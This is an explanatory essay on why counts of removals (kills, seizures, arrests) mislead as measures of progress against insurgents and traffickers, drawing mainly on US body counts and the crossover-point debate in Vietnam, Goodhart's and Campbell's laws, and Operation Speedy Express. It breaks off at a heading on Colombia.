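# Misleading success metrics in campaigns against insurgents, traffickers and autonomous AI populations

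## Degradation campaigns and the ways their progress is measured

A degradation campaign is a sustained effort to reduce an adversary's capacity to do harm without expecting to eliminate the adversary. Governments have fought insurgencies, drug-trafficking organisations and terrorist networks this way, usually because they were too dispersed, too well hidden or too quick to recover to be destroyed. Governments may one day fight autonomous AI populations the same way, meaning sets of AI agents that run without authorisation and can start more agents themselves. Such a campaign has no surrender or final arrest to mark its end, so the people in charge need another sign that it is working. They most often report counts of what they have removed, such as fighters killed, tonnes of cocaine seized, leaders captured or accounts closed. Whether these counts are evidence of anything beyond the campaign's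 own activity depends on several other facts about the adversary.

### Degradation and eradication

Public health defines these aims more exactly than soldiers or police do. Khawar, Donovan and colleagues (2023), in *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases*, set out the hierarchy of terms that a workshop of specialists drew up in 1997. Disease control means reducing cases, illness or deaths to a locally acceptable level, which takes continued action to maintain. Elimination means zero cases or infections within a defined area, again with continued action to prevent a return. Eradication means that the zero is permanent and worldwide, so the work can stop. Of the 27 infectious conditions whose goals Khawar and colleagues reviewed, only smallpox has been eradicated.

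Suppression of an armed group or AI population corresponds to disease control. It means keeping the population, or the harm it does, below a stated level for as long as the effort continues. The choice of level is partly political. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA)* (2012), a briefing on how US agencies plan and report, notes that people may disagree about how to define "success" for a government programme.

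A suppression campaign has to continue after it reaches its target, and officials who call the target elimination invite others to think the work is finished. *Quantitative analyses and modelling to support achievement of the 2020 goals*, a paper on neglected tropical diseases, criticises the same usage in health policy, where "elimination as a public health problem" has become the common name for what is formally only control. The looser word helps to keep politicians motivated, but the paper's models indicate that most of the diseases would need continued intervention just to stay at the level reached. The paper also interprets the experience with leprosy as showing that easing off stalls progress at best and causes a rebound at worst. Insurgents and traffickers can see a campaign easing and plan around it, which makes them in one respect harder to suppress than a parasite.

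### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Planners commonly sort a campaign's possible measures into inputs, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are resources such as money, troops and flying hours. Outputs are what the campaign produces with them, and outcomes are the effects that follow. The U.S. Code's *Federal Government and agency performance plans* (2011) defines an output measure as a record of "activity or effort" and an outcome measure as an assessment of a programme's results against its intended purpose. In a degradation campaign, output measures count what the campaign did, such as kills, seizures, arrests and accounts closed. Outcome measures track the condition the campaign is meant to change, such as attacks, drug deaths or the adversary's size.

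INTRAC's *Outputs, outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide to these terms for development work, warns that agencies neither define nor apply them consistently. This inconsistency does real damage with a figure like "insurgents killed". A staff officer can present it as an outcome by arguing that a dead insurgent is a change in the enemy, but the figure still records what the campaign did and does not show the enemy's present size.

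The ALSSA Center's *Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual shared by the US Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Space Force, defines a measure of performance as a gauge of how well a force carries out an action, or "doing things right". A measure of effectiveness, which concerns "doing the right things", tracks change in the state of a system by comparing observations over time.

One of the manual's examples involves a degradation goal. To control the air around a capital city, allied forces must degrade the enemy's air forces there "to less than 30%" by attacking enemy airfields. The change in the number of sorties they fly against those airfields is a measure of performance, and the change in the number of contacts with the enemy near the capital is a measure of effectiveness. The example does not specify whether the 30 per cent refers to aircraft, pilots or flights, and contacts could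 fall because the enemy is holding aircraft back for later. In general, the ALSSA Center recommends establishing a baseline before operations begin and asking questions that might disprove the favoured interpretation.

The manual lists three reasons why a completed task may have no effect. The force may have chosen the wrong task, it may have done the right task badly, or the adversary may have countered it.

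### The balance equation

The most ordinary way to counter a campaign of removals is to replace what it removes. For any group that can recruit, buy or copy its way back, the bookkeeping is:

*strength next year = strength this year + replacements − losses*

If a group of 10,000 members loses 3,000 in a year and recruits 3,500, it ends the year with 10,500. If it loses 500 and recruits 200, it ends with 9,700. The first campaign can report six times as many removals as the second, even though it leaves a larger group in place.

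To tell whether a group is shrinking, an analyst needs both the number of removals and the replacement rate, which is how fast the adversary replaces lost people, goods, leaders or running copies. The alternative is to measure the group's strength at the start and end of the year, which shows whether it shrank without the count of removals. Attrition is the strategy of inflicting losses until the adversary can no longer replace them or will no longer bear them. Its material aim is to reach the crossover point, when losses begin to exceed replacements. In an October 2003 memo, which Hoover Press later reprinted, US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld wrote that "we lack metrics to know if we are winning or losing", and asked in effect whether the United States was removing terrorists faster than others were producing them.

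A defender of the campaign that removed 3,000 people could fairly argue that 3,500 might have joined the group anyway. In that case, the group would have reached 13,500 without the campaign, 3,000 more than it did. But the losses may have drawn recruits, because the killings angered relatives or because the vacancies paid well. If 500 people would have joined anyway and each loss brought in one more, the group would have reached 10,500 without the campaign, and the removals did not reduce its size. Both accounts fit the same figures, so choosing between them requires an estimate of recruitment without the campaign, which a count of losses cannot provide.

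Trends in the number of removals are no easier to interpret. Suppose a group of 10,000 recruits 3,000 members a year and a campaign removes 30 per cent of its members annually. The group stays at 10,000, and the campaign can report 3,000 removals every year. If the campaign starts removing 60 per cent instead, it removes 6,000 members in the first year, 4,200 in the second and 3,480 in the third. Annual removals continue to fall towards 3,000 as the group shrinks towards 5,000. Anyone who judged the campaign by this count would conclude that it was becoming less effective while it was still shrinking the group.

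The opposite error arises when existing members bring in new ones, so that intake grows with the group. If yearly intake is 40 per cent of the group's strength and losses are 30 per cent, a group of 10,000 grows by a tenth annually. Removals then rise from 3,000 to 3,300 to 3,630, which looks like steady improvement but happens only because there are more targets. Real groups do not recruit or lose members at such fixed rates, but the example shows that a rising or falling count alone cannot establish whether a campaign is working.

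### Four premises

An official who moves from "we removed this much" to "the adversary is weaker and does less harm" is relying on four premises:

1. The count is accurate.
2. What the campaign removed mattered to the group's capacity.
3. Removals exceed replacements.
4. The lost capacity reduces the harm that the campaign exists to prevent.

*Measuring the Leverage* (Builder, 1993), a RAND study of how to assess military help against drug smuggling, gives a hypothetical example. An air force is ordered to stop an enemy's supplies from crossing a river, and it destroys two of the four bridges. Builder remarks that few people would call the operation 50 per cent successful. Photographs can confirm how many bridges are down, but that number would come close to measuring interdiction only if the enemy had been using every bridge to its full capacity, if he had no other way to get supplies across,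 and if the outcome of the conflict depended on those supplies.

Builder's conditions correspond to the premises about importance, replacement and harm. If the bridges had spare capacity, the two that remain can carry the whole load, and the air force has destroyed capacity the enemy did not need. If the enemy has barges, he can use them to restore the flow of supplies. If his troops live off the land, the air force could stop all supplies at the river without affecting the fighting. The premises can also fail one at a time. A campaign may count its captures exactly, and capture people who mattered, but find that all of them have been replaced a few months later. Or a group may really shrink and still do as much damage as before, because planting bombs takes few people.

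A low count does not prove failure either. Builder gives the example of a border crossing where guards have caught no smugglers and found no drugs. The guards may have frightened the smugglers off, or they may have closed the crossing to all traffic, including legal trade. Perhaps no drugs ever came that way, or perhaps the guards' methods do not work against those the smugglers use. A count of zero is consistent with both complete success and complete failure, and only information about the traffic the guards did not catch could show which occurred.

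### Why campaigns report outputs

That information is usually the hardest to get. Builder reports that Michael Anderberg, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, examined six candidate measures of drug interdiction in 1991 and found them all inadequate. Those with good data had little connection with the mission, while those with a sound connection needed data that nobody could foreseeably collect. An organisation that must report something every month will tend to use the measures it has data for.

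Outputs are also attractive because they are available quickly, are clearly the organisation's own work and are within its control. A unit knows by evening how many people it arrested that day. *Managing for sustainable development results*, guidance for aid ministries from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, says that organisations fully control their inputs, activities and outputs but only partly control outcomes. *Key terms*, a local-government glossary of performance measurement, gives property crime rates as an example of a condition that takes longer to change because many factors and jurisdictions influence it. The Congressional Research Service notes that events outside a programme, such as a natural disaster or an economic downturn, can also change its figures whatever its staff do. If a bad harvest leads to more attacks in a province, a commander judged on the number of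 attacks may be blamed for the increase.

Career incentives have the same effect. Crane (2012), reviewing Gregory Daddis's book *No Sure Victory*, writes that the US Army relied on body counts in Vietnam partly because commanders on short tours wanted to show results quickly. When promotion depends on a number, people also have reason to distort it.

The chain of command is another, less discreditable reason. In Builder's account, each commander answers for his own task, and the officer who assigned it is responsible for judging what it contributed to the next larger objective. A squadron reports the bridges it bombed, and someone above it must judge how much that helped. This division of labour is sensible as long as someone at each level makes that judgement. In drug interdiction, the chain passes at some point from the armed forces to civilian agencies, and Builder argues that the military's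 responsibility for assessment ends there. The tally can therefore reach the civilian agencies without anyone having judged what it contributed.

There is still a good case for collecting outputs. Builder holds that the need to measure may be mostly a need to find out what is broken, and outcome figures alone are poor at showing that. If attacks in a district have not fallen after a year of planned patrols, the attack figures cannot show whether patrolling does not work or the patrols never left their base. The commander should change the plan in the first case and carry it out in the second, and only a record of patrols can show which case applies. *Performance Measurement and Evaluation*, a US government guide, describes routine measurement as a way to track progress towards targets, prompt adjustments and give early warning when operations change. Establishing that a programme caused an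 outcome requires evaluation, which can compare the programme with its absence or with an alternative. Builder also gives a moral reason to measure, which is that officers who send people out at night in small boats owe them some account of whether the mission was worth the risk.

A count can sometimes stand in for an outcome. An air force that has lost access to its factories and suppliers cannot replace aircraft within the time that matters, so every confirmed loss of a working aircraft reduces its strength, and only the premise about harm is still in doubt. Outputs may also satisfy a government's purpose directly. If it sends the armed forces against smugglers mainly to show that it is using every means it has, then, as Builder observes, the commitment represents success more than the results do. An official may defend a campaign on that ground, but cannot then offer its seizures as evidence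 that the smugglers are weaker.

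## Body counts and attrition in Vietnam

From 1965 the United States fought in South Vietnam against the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency in the south, and the regular soldiers North Vietnam sent to join it. Mueller (1980) explains in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* that American leaders hoped to hurt the communists until they gave up the war in the south, at least for a time. Washington did not intend to overthrow the government in Hanoi. The war was therefore a degradation campaign on a very large scale. Its best-known measure was the body count, the number of enemy dead that US and South Vietnamese units reported.

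### Why the command counted bodies

Vietnam had no front line, so generals could not follow progress on a map as they had in the Second World War. Gregory Daddis, the army officer and historian who wrote *No Sure Victory*, told OUPblog that unconventional wars lack the "visible yardsticks" that front lines provide. The original political aims in Vietnam were to have more South Vietnamese living in secure areas and fewer areas open to the communists. *Measuring the Metrics Problem in Vietnam*, HistoryNet's review of Daddis's book, describes how hard it was for MACV, the US military command in Saigon, to know whether a village was really pacified. Patrols could count the dead, but MACV could not easily tell whether an enemy unit had stopped fighting because of its losses or because it was waiting for a better moment.

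A strategy of attrition also required commanders to know how many of the enemy they were killing. General William Westmoreland, who commanded MACV, told President Lyndon Johnson in April 1967 that "in the final analysis we are fighting a war of attrition" (*U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, Pentagon Papers). Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, defends the body count on the ground that much of the American effort went into fighting organised, well-equipped units, and that the number of enemy dead was useful information for that part of the war.

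Platoons and companies counted the enemy bodies they had found, or thought they had left behind, and reported the total up the chain of command to Saigon. Askonas describes the collection at platoon level as haphazard. According to Mueller, two units might count the same body, a dead civilian might be counted as a soldier, and an officer who wanted to impress his superiors might invent the figure. The count could also be too low, because communist troops went to great lengths to hide their dead and nobody could inspect most of the places that aircraft and artillery hit. MACV added an allowance for wounded men who died later. Analysts in Washington then compared weekly losses with an estimate of how many men the enemy could replace.

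### The crossover point

Westmoreland's strategy centered on reaching the crossover point, at which US and South Vietnamese forces would inflict losses faster than the enemy could replace them through recruitment in the south and infiltration from the north. Robert Komer, a White House adviser, suspected at the end of 1966 that the war had reached this point. On 27 April 1967, Westmoreland told Johnson that enemy strength in South Vietnam stood at 285,000 and that the crossover had apparently come in March everywhere except the two northernmost provinces.

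Johnson asked Westmoreland, "When we add divisions can't the enemy add divisions?" Westmoreland conceded that it probably would. The enemy had eight divisions in the south and could deploy twelve, though it would have trouble supplying them. He estimated that with the 470,000 US troops already planned, the war could go on for five years unless the enemy's will broke or the Viet Cong's organisation unravelled. With 565,000 troops it could last three years, and with 665,000, two. By his own estimates, passing the crossover point did not mean that the war was nearly over.

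His exception was significant because the two northern provinces lay closest to North Vietnam and the enemy was building up its forces there that spring. Leaving them out excluded some of the places where replacements were arriving. According to countrywide figures released that same week and recorded in the Pentagon Papers, the communists lost nearly 25,000 men in the first twelve weeks of 1967, but infiltration from the north exceeded those losses by nearly 4,000.

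These figures do not quite refute Westmoreland, who was speaking of one month and most of the country. They omit southerners who joined the Viet Cong, whose inclusion would weaken his claim, but they also put enemy losses lower than another official estimate did. The Pentagon's Systems Analysis office put losses from all causes that quarter at 3,188 a week, or about 38,000 over twelve weeks, some 9,000 more than the number of infiltrators. By that estimate, the enemy had passed the crossover point only if fewer than 9,000 southerners had enlisted, and nobody had a reliable figure for southern recruitment. Komer, who believed that the United States was winning, told Johnson on 24 April that he "flatly" questioned the estimates of enemy strength, especially those of Viet Cong recruiting and losses.

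### The accuracy of the count

In September 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a former officer in the Vietnam War, sent a questionnaire to the 173 army generals who had held command positions in it, and two-thirds replied. Of these, 61 per cent called the body count "often inflated", 26 per cent called it "within reason accurate" and 3 per cent thought it too low. The other 10 per cent gave some other answer or none. Mueller, who reproduces these results from Kinnard's book *The War Managers* (1977), considers the options badly worded, since a general could believe that the count was often inflated and still reasonably accurate. The word "often" also doesn't indicate how much the count was inflated.

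Askonas argues that the totals in Saigon were off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent. He accepts that officers padded their reports, but thinks this affected small infantry patrols most. He writes that the largest share of the deaths in the count came from artillery and bombing, which staffs assessed in a more controlled and conservative way. If so, most generals could have seen inflated reports while the total stayed close to the truth.

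But he cites no casualty figures for this estimate, and his point about artillery and bombing is hard to reconcile with other testimony. Westmoreland maintained that the count often left out deaths from artillery and bombing. Mueller cites a message in which the US embassy asked how anyone could learn whether people had been inside the hundreds of buildings and boats that air strikes and shelling destroyed every day. An assessment made under those conditions might have been conservative, but it is hard to see what could have checked it.

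Analysts who reviewed the same 70 captured documents disagreed about the body count's accuracy. One study confirmed the 1966 count to within 1.8 per cent, but the Systems Analysis office concluded that the count was at least 30 per cent too high. Mueller's estimate implies a larger error. The official total for 1965 to 1974 was 950,765 communist battle deaths. He thinks 500,000 to 600,000 is more likely, which would make the official total 58 to 90 per cent too high. He notes that his range is about twice the combined US and South Vietnamese dead, and that it is similar to the half a million deaths that General Vo Nguyen Giap, the North Vietnamese commander, admitted to in a 1969 interview. But the war had six years left when Giap spoke, and Mueller says his estimate may be conservative.

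Everyone in this dispute agrees that communist losses were enormous, and even a poor body count was enough to show that. The count was much less useful for comparing two battalions, whose commanders might have inflated their reports by different amounts, or for judging whether losses had narrowly exceeded replacements.

### Whom the command counted as the enemy

A body count is a poor guide to an army's remaining capacity until someone decides who belongs to the army. In 1967 MACV and the CIA had a long dispute over the enemy's order of battle, the list of its units and their strengths. CIA analysts had evidence that communist regulars and irregulars together might number half a million, but MACV insisted that the total could be no higher than 300,000.

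Much of the difference came from whether to count part-time village militia, known as self-defence forces. MACV had a reasonable argument for leaving them out. Many were poorly armed and seldom went far from home, and counting them as soldiers would make the enemy look far stronger although nothing on the battlefield had changed. The CIA analysts replied that the militia laid mines and booby traps that killed Americans, and that they helped to sustain the full-time units. MACV also had a motive for defending the lower figure, because its officers had been reporting heavy enemy losses and forecasting a crossover, and a sudden jump in estimated enemy strength would have been awkward to explain. The intelligence agencies gave the president the lower figure, over protests from some of their own staff.

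The rate of attrition implied by a body count depends on the estimate of the enemy's total strength. Losses of 2,000 a week come to 104,000 a year, which is more than a third of a force of 300,000 but about a fifth of a force of 500,000. The calculation also goes wrong if the losses and the total use different definitions of the enemy. A patrol that killed a militiaman would normally report one enemy dead. If the order of battle left out militiamen, the command was subtracting his death from a total that had never included him.

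MACV's definition of enemy forces, which excluded militia, also affected the count of replacements. When a militiaman joined a full-time guerrilla unit, a staff that excluded militia would record a new recruit, while a staff that included them would record a transfer and see that the militia had shrunk by one. The definition therefore hid part of the reserve from which the enemy replaced its losses, even if it gave a fair picture of the troops a US battalion was likely to meet in battle.

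The dead included civilians, which raises a more basic doubt about whether the campaign was reducing enemy capacity. The small number of weapons recovered in the later Operation Speedy Express strengthened that doubt. The historian Guenter Lewy cut the official total by 30 per cent and then assumed that a third of the remaining dead were civilians, which left 444,000 communist soldiers. Mueller objects that the 30 per cent cut already allowed for civilians, so Lewy partly subtracted them twice. Neither had a direct count of civilian deaths.

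### Who started the fights

In March 1967 Westmoreland asked for more troops. His "minimum essential" request would have added about 84,000 to the force already approved, and his "optimum" request about 200,000. Alain Enthoven, the assistant secretary of defense who ran the Systems Analysis office, had his staff work out how the extra troops would affect the enemy. The Pentagon Papers reproduce the staff's drafts.

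The analysts assumed, in Westmoreland's favour, that enemy losses would rise in proportion to the size of the US force and that the unusually high losses of early 1967 would continue. On those assumptions, the smaller reinforcement would bring enemy losses to 3,404 a week and the larger one to 3,696. Intelligence agencies estimated that the enemy could replace 3,265 men a week indefinitely. The larger reinforcement would therefore push losses past the crossover point by 431 men a week, and at that rate eliminating the enemy's forces would take more than ten years.

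The accuracy of the count mattered most here, because a margin of 431 is less than 12 per cent of 3,696. If the loss figures as a whole were 15 per cent too high, an error that Askonas regards as compatible with a reasonably accurate count, the larger force would never reach the crossover point. If losses fell to their 1966 average, about 2,100 a week for the force already approved, neither reinforcement would bring the enemy close to that point.

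Enthoven's staff did not believe the first assumption either. Between the first and last quarters of 1966, US forces grew by 23 per cent but enemy losses rose by only 13 per cent. To find out why, the analysts took detailed accounts of 56 fights from that year that involved a platoon or more and sorted them by how each had developed.

| How the fight developed | Fights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy attacked US troops as they landed | 7 | 12.5% |
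| Enemy made an organised attack on a US defensive position | 17 | 30.4% |
| Enemy ambushed or encircled a moving US unit | 13 | 23.2% |
| US unit met a dug-in enemy whose position surprised its commander | 7 | 12.5% |
| US unit attacked a dug-in enemy whose position its commander knew | 3 | 5.4% |
| US unit ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 | 8.9% |
| Both sides met by chance | 4 | 7.1% |

In 47 of the 56 fights (84 per cent), the enemy knowingly chose to stand and fight. In 44 it also had the advantage of surprise. An earlier study, ARCOV, examined different battles from late 1965 and early 1966 and found that the enemy started 88 per cent of them.

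Enthoven reasoned that if the communists decided when most fights took place, they also had a good deal of control over how many men they lost. When losses became too heavy, they could stop attacking, rebuild their units and wait. He thought that whatever the size of the US force, they could probably hold their losses to about 2,000 a week, less than two-thirds of the number they could replace. The communists therefore had some control over their losses as well as their replacements, though the Americans had been treating those losses as something US forces controlled.

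Fifty-six fights is a small sample, and the analysts chose them because good accounts existed, which may have favoured larger and more dramatic battles. The study also covered only ground combat. If Askonas is right that artillery and bombing caused the largest share of the counted deaths, a decision to avoid battle would have protected the communists from only part of their losses. But Enthoven also had evidence, independent of the sample, that monthly enemy losses rose and fell with the enemy's own offensives. They rose in the first quarter of 1967, when the communists were attacking, and fell afterwards.

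Some US commanders apparently hoped to exhaust North Vietnam's supply of young men, but Mueller reports that Defense Department analysts found this physically impossible. *Crossover Points* quotes the military historian Dave Palmer, who described Westmoreland as trying to kill a tree "by plucking leaves faster than new ones could sprout".

### Losses and the will to continue

Attrition can still work when the enemy has men left, because its leaders may decide that the war is no longer worth the losses. Most American hopes rested on this, and Mueller set out to test whether those hopes had been foolish. He estimated that between 2.5 and 3 per cent of the communist side's pre-war population died in battle. He compared this share with the losses in 100 international wars since 1816, using figures that J. David Singer and Melvin Small published in 1972.

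Hardly any of the hundreds of participants had lost as much as 2 per cent. The exceptions were mostly industrial states in the two world wars, such as France, which lost 3.3 per cent in the first, and Germany and the Soviet Union, which each lost about 4.4 per cent in the second. Paraguay won its war with Bolivia in the 1930s despite losing 5.6 per cent. Japan surrendered in 1945 after losing 1.4 per cent. Mueller concluded that American leaders had misjudged North Vietnam but that their mistake was reasonable, since almost any other government would have given up sooner.

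Mueller calculated his percentage from a population of 20 million, adding to North Vietnam's 15.9 million people about four million southerners whom he took to be loyal to the communist side. As a share of the whole of Vietnam's population, about 30 million, the same deaths come to between 1.7 and 2 per cent, which is still high but less exceptional compared with other wars. North Korea also poses a problem for his argument, because it may have lost 6 per cent of its population. Mueller replies that it had lost its own war well before its losses reached that level and that only Chinese intervention saved it.

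The length of the war also matters, because Mueller's percentages are totals. Vietnam's losses accumulated over about ten years, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the population a year, while Germany lost its 4.4 per cent in less than six years. A government can replace soldiers more easily when it loses them slowly, because a new group of young men reaches military age each year. The communists' total losses may therefore have been close to unprecedented while the yearly rate, which determines whether an army shrinks, remained bearable.

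In a reply published alongside Mueller's article, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that Mueller had undervalued what the communists were fighting for. Mueller treated South Vietnam as a territory that Hanoi wanted but could live without. Betts thought that Hanoi regarded it as part of its own country, so unification was close to an absolute goal that Hanoi would still want as its losses rose. For the United States, Southeast Asia was a secondary theatre. Betts argued that this difference in stakes, which a comparison of losses leaves out, explains why the stronger side gave up first.

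Attrition also worked against the Americans. HistoryNet's *In the war's biggest operation, Westmoreland won his 'big unit' campaign* reports that Hanoi's commander in the south expected the high casualties from Westmoreland's strategy to make the United States quit. According to the Pentagon Papers, the communists lost 4.2 men for every US or allied soldier killed in the second half of 1966, up from 3.3 in the previous six months. The ratio looked favourable in Saigon, but deaths among US and other foreign troops had doubled, and American voters had to accept most of those deaths. Mueller calls the war a costly triumph for the strategy of attrition and concludes that Hanoi was the side that made it work.

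Betts also describes a period in which the Americans destroyed much of the Viet Cong's capacity without removing the threat, because another force was able to take their place. The Viet Cong lost their best units and much of their political organisation in the Tet offensive of early 1968. Betts writes that it is only a slight exaggeration to say that the United States and Saigon won the war against the insurgents over the next four years. More people lived beyond Viet Cong control, and the roads became safer. But the Saigon government failed to fill the space the Viet Cong had left, and the North Vietnamese army took over most of the heavy fighting. It invaded with 14 divisions in 1972 and conquered the south in 1975.

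### The case for attrition

A good defence of Westmoreland starts in 1965, when South Vietnam was close to defeat. Large Viet Cong units had almost wiped out the village pacification programme over the previous year, and he concluded that no village could be safe until those units were destroyed or at least driven away. Daddis (2024), in *Reconsidering American Strategy in Vietnam*, adds that North Vietnam sent seven regiments and twenty separate battalions south in 1965 alone. Village police could not have stopped them. Westmoreland planned for US troops to hold off the large units while South Vietnamese forces, who knew the language and the people, protected the villages.

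Even Enthoven's office, the strategy's severest critic inside the government, accepted that the first 17 US and allied battalions had ended the slide towards defeat by July 1965. Planners that year also had historical grounds for expecting Hanoi to relent. Mueller points out that guerrillas had given up in Greece, Malaya and the Philippines, and that the communist side in Korea had settled for the pre-war border. He also cites a study of 40 wars by Steven Rosen, in which the stronger side won about 60 per cent of the time even when it was less willing to bear losses.

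On this view, the enemy's power to refuse battle is less damaging than it looks, because a regiment hiding in the jungle to save its men is not attacking a town. If the shield works well, contacts become rare and the body count falls, for the same reason that Builder's border guards might catch no smugglers.

In Operation Fairfax, three US and three South Vietnamese battalions worked together to secure an area on the edge of Saigon. Each US battalion killed fewer than one Viet Cong a day, so by the body count the operation was a poor use of troops. Observers nevertheless called it a success because enemy attacks near the city were falling steadily. Enthoven's staff found that most of the Viet Cong's local organisation had moved away without being captured, and that residents were waiting to see whether it would return. The US battalions were still there more than two months after they should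 have left. The operation suppressed the enemy and protected people while the troops stayed, but it did not make the enemy less able to come back, which was what attrition had promised.

### What the command did with its figures

Daddis disputes the popular story that Westmoreland cared only about the body count. He argues that Westmoreland used the word "attrition" mainly to warn that the war would be long, and never treated killing as the war's final purpose. This corrects the cruder histories, but it is in tension with an April 1967 conversation in which Westmoreland described to Johnson a "meat-grinder" that would kill large numbers of the enemy and leave the Americans doing little better than holding their own. Westmoreland clearly had wider political aims, but when the president asked him how the war was going, he answered with a calculation about losses and replacements.

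The command had many figures besides the body count. Askonas, who draws mainly on *No Sure Victory*, writes that it collected more than 180 measures, including the Hamlet Evaluation System's ratings of village security, and that computers in Saigon processed them day and night. According to HistoryNet, the army produced 14,000 pounds of paper reports a day. Daddis argues in *No Sure Victory* that the army gathered far more information than it could analyse, and that collecting statistics became a substitute for understanding the war. Officers tended to measure what was easy to measure, such as shells fired or ambushes set. They also confused effectiveness with progress. A battalion could win every fight in its district without strengthening the Saigon government's weak hold there.

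Askonas blames the failure on the lack of a strategy definite enough for analysts to know which of the 180 measures mattered. More analysts would not have helped much without one. He seems to be right, because the army already had evidence of who started the fights. Line commanders' reports to MACV after their battles broadly agreed with the study of the 56 fights, although Enthoven's staff found them vague. MACV had even told the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, that the enemy could refuse to fight when it wanted to. In a memorandum of 4 May 1967, Enthoven complained to McNamara that this fact had "played no role" in MACV's analysis of its strategy or troop needs.

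## What happens when officers are rewarded for the count

The body count would have been a poor guide to progress in Vietnam even if every officer had reported it honestly, because it left out the enemy's replacements and freedom to avoid battle. Officers' careers also depended on the count, which gave them a reason to raise it by any means. A command may be able to keep a count that was useful until people were rewarded for it, and change only the rewards, but it needs a different measure if the count never tracked the enemy's strength.

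### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell stated a well-known law about how measures deteriorate once people act on them. He argued that the more officials rely on a quantitative social indicator for their decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was Vietnam, where he thought the body count had given soldiers the new goal of having bodies to count.

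The economist Charles Goodhart stated the other law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that he meant this as a humorous aside. Central banks had targeted certain measures of the money supply because these had moved predictably with the rest of the economy, but the relationships then broke down most severely for the measures they had chosen. Goodhart (2006) used the same wording in an article on inflation in Europe's monetary union.

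Goodhart was concerned with prediction, and a statistical relationship can break down without any cheating because people change their behaviour. Campbell was also concerned with damage to the activity being measured. An officer who invents ten dead guerrillas distorts the figure, but one who has ten farmers shot and reports them as guerrillas also damages the campaign, even though his count of bodies is accurate.

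Research on central banking also suggests a way to distinguish a measure that was always bad from one that became unreliable once it was targeted. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes a 1985 study by the economist Andersen of several measures of the money supply in a range of developed economies. In each country, the targeted measure had a different relationship to the economy from the untargeted ones. If all the measures had become unreliable together, the cause could have been an oil shock or another upheaval. The equivalent test for a body count is to compare units under strong pressure to report kills with units under less.

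### When one task is counted and another is not

A reward can also do harm even when the measure stays accurate. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who can measure only some of its staff's tasks.

Suppose an officer divides his effort between hunting guerrillas, which his superiors count, and protecting villages, which they do not. Let *x* be his effort on hunting, *y* his effort on protection and *r* the reward for each unit of hunting. He also gets 6 units of satisfaction from each unit of protection, so he would do some of it for nothing. His payoff is:

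*r·x + 6y − ½x² − ½y² − ½xy*

The squared terms make each extra unit of a task more tiring than the last, and the final term makes work on one task add to the strain of the other. For rewards between 3 and 12, the officer does best by choosing *x* = 4(*r* − 3)/3 and *y* = 8 − 2*r*/3. Below 3, he does no hunting. Suppose also that a unit of hunting is worth 1 to the campaign and a unit of protection 3.

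| Reward per unit of hunting | Effort on hunting | Effort on protection | Value to the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

As the reward rises, the count climbs from 0 to 12 and the campaign loses a third of its value. This happens even though the officer has not lied, and a more accurate count would not help. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why employers may pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and staff respond strongly to bonuses.

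Rewarding hunting is not always harmful, however. If hunting and protecting villages did not compete for the officer's energy, he would protect villages just as much however strongly hunting was rewarded. And if a unit of protection were worth less than twice a unit of hunting, stronger rewards would raise the campaign's total value. A commander facing large enemy units about to overrun a province could reasonably reward fighting and accept some neglect of the villages.

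### Operation Speedy Express

A high body count was crucial for promotion among American officers in Vietnam. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020), a paper mainly about Colombia, draws on histories of the war to describe the incentives. Many senior officers set "production quotas" for their units, and in one unit, soldiers with confirmed kills got three days' leave at the beach.

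From December 1968 to May 1969, the US Army's 9th Infantry Division carried out Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, a heavily populated farming region in southern Vietnam. Its support ranged from helicopter gunships to B-52 bombers. According to Type Investigations (2008), the division claimed 10,899 enemy dead and lost 267 Americans, but captured only 748 weapons. That is about 41 reported enemy dead for each American killed and nearly 15 for each weapon captured. An official US account, Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*, gives similar figures and acknowledges that journalists and others later questioned the ratio of casualties to weapons.

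The ratio is a useful check because a unit could report a death on its own word but needed a weapon to report a capture. Too few weapons could mean that units were inventing deaths or shooting unarmed civilians. It could also mean that guerrillas carried off their dead comrades' rifles, that the rifles sank in canals and flooded fields, or that aircraft killed people in places no patrol searched afterwards. Some people who worked for the Viet Cong, such as porters, may have carried no weapon. A senior officer of the division said helicopter crews often caught unarmed enemies in open fields. Villagers said these were farmers, shot while they worked in their rice fields. Both accounts fit the ratio, so the army had good reason to investigate, but the ratio alone could not show why so few weapons were captured.

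In June 1972, *Newsweek* published an inquiry by its correspondent Kevin Buckley that put the civilian dead as high as 5,000, as NZPA-Reuter's *Mekong Toll* reported. The army's inspector general then reviewed the operation and concluded in a confidential report that there may have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. "Casualties" can include the wounded. If all these civilians died and the division counted every one as an enemy, they made up 46 to 64 per cent of the body count.

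Even that would not fully explain the missing weapons, because it would leave between 3,900 and 5,900 enemy dead, or five to eight for each weapon recovered. Either the civilian toll was even higher, or some of the gap comes from invented reports and unrecovered rifles.

Speedy Express is weaker evidence about the effect of rewarding officers for the count than about the reliability of the count itself. The division used enormous firepower in a crowded area, which would have killed many civilians even if nobody's promotion had depended on the number of dead.

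### Rewards for kills in Colombia

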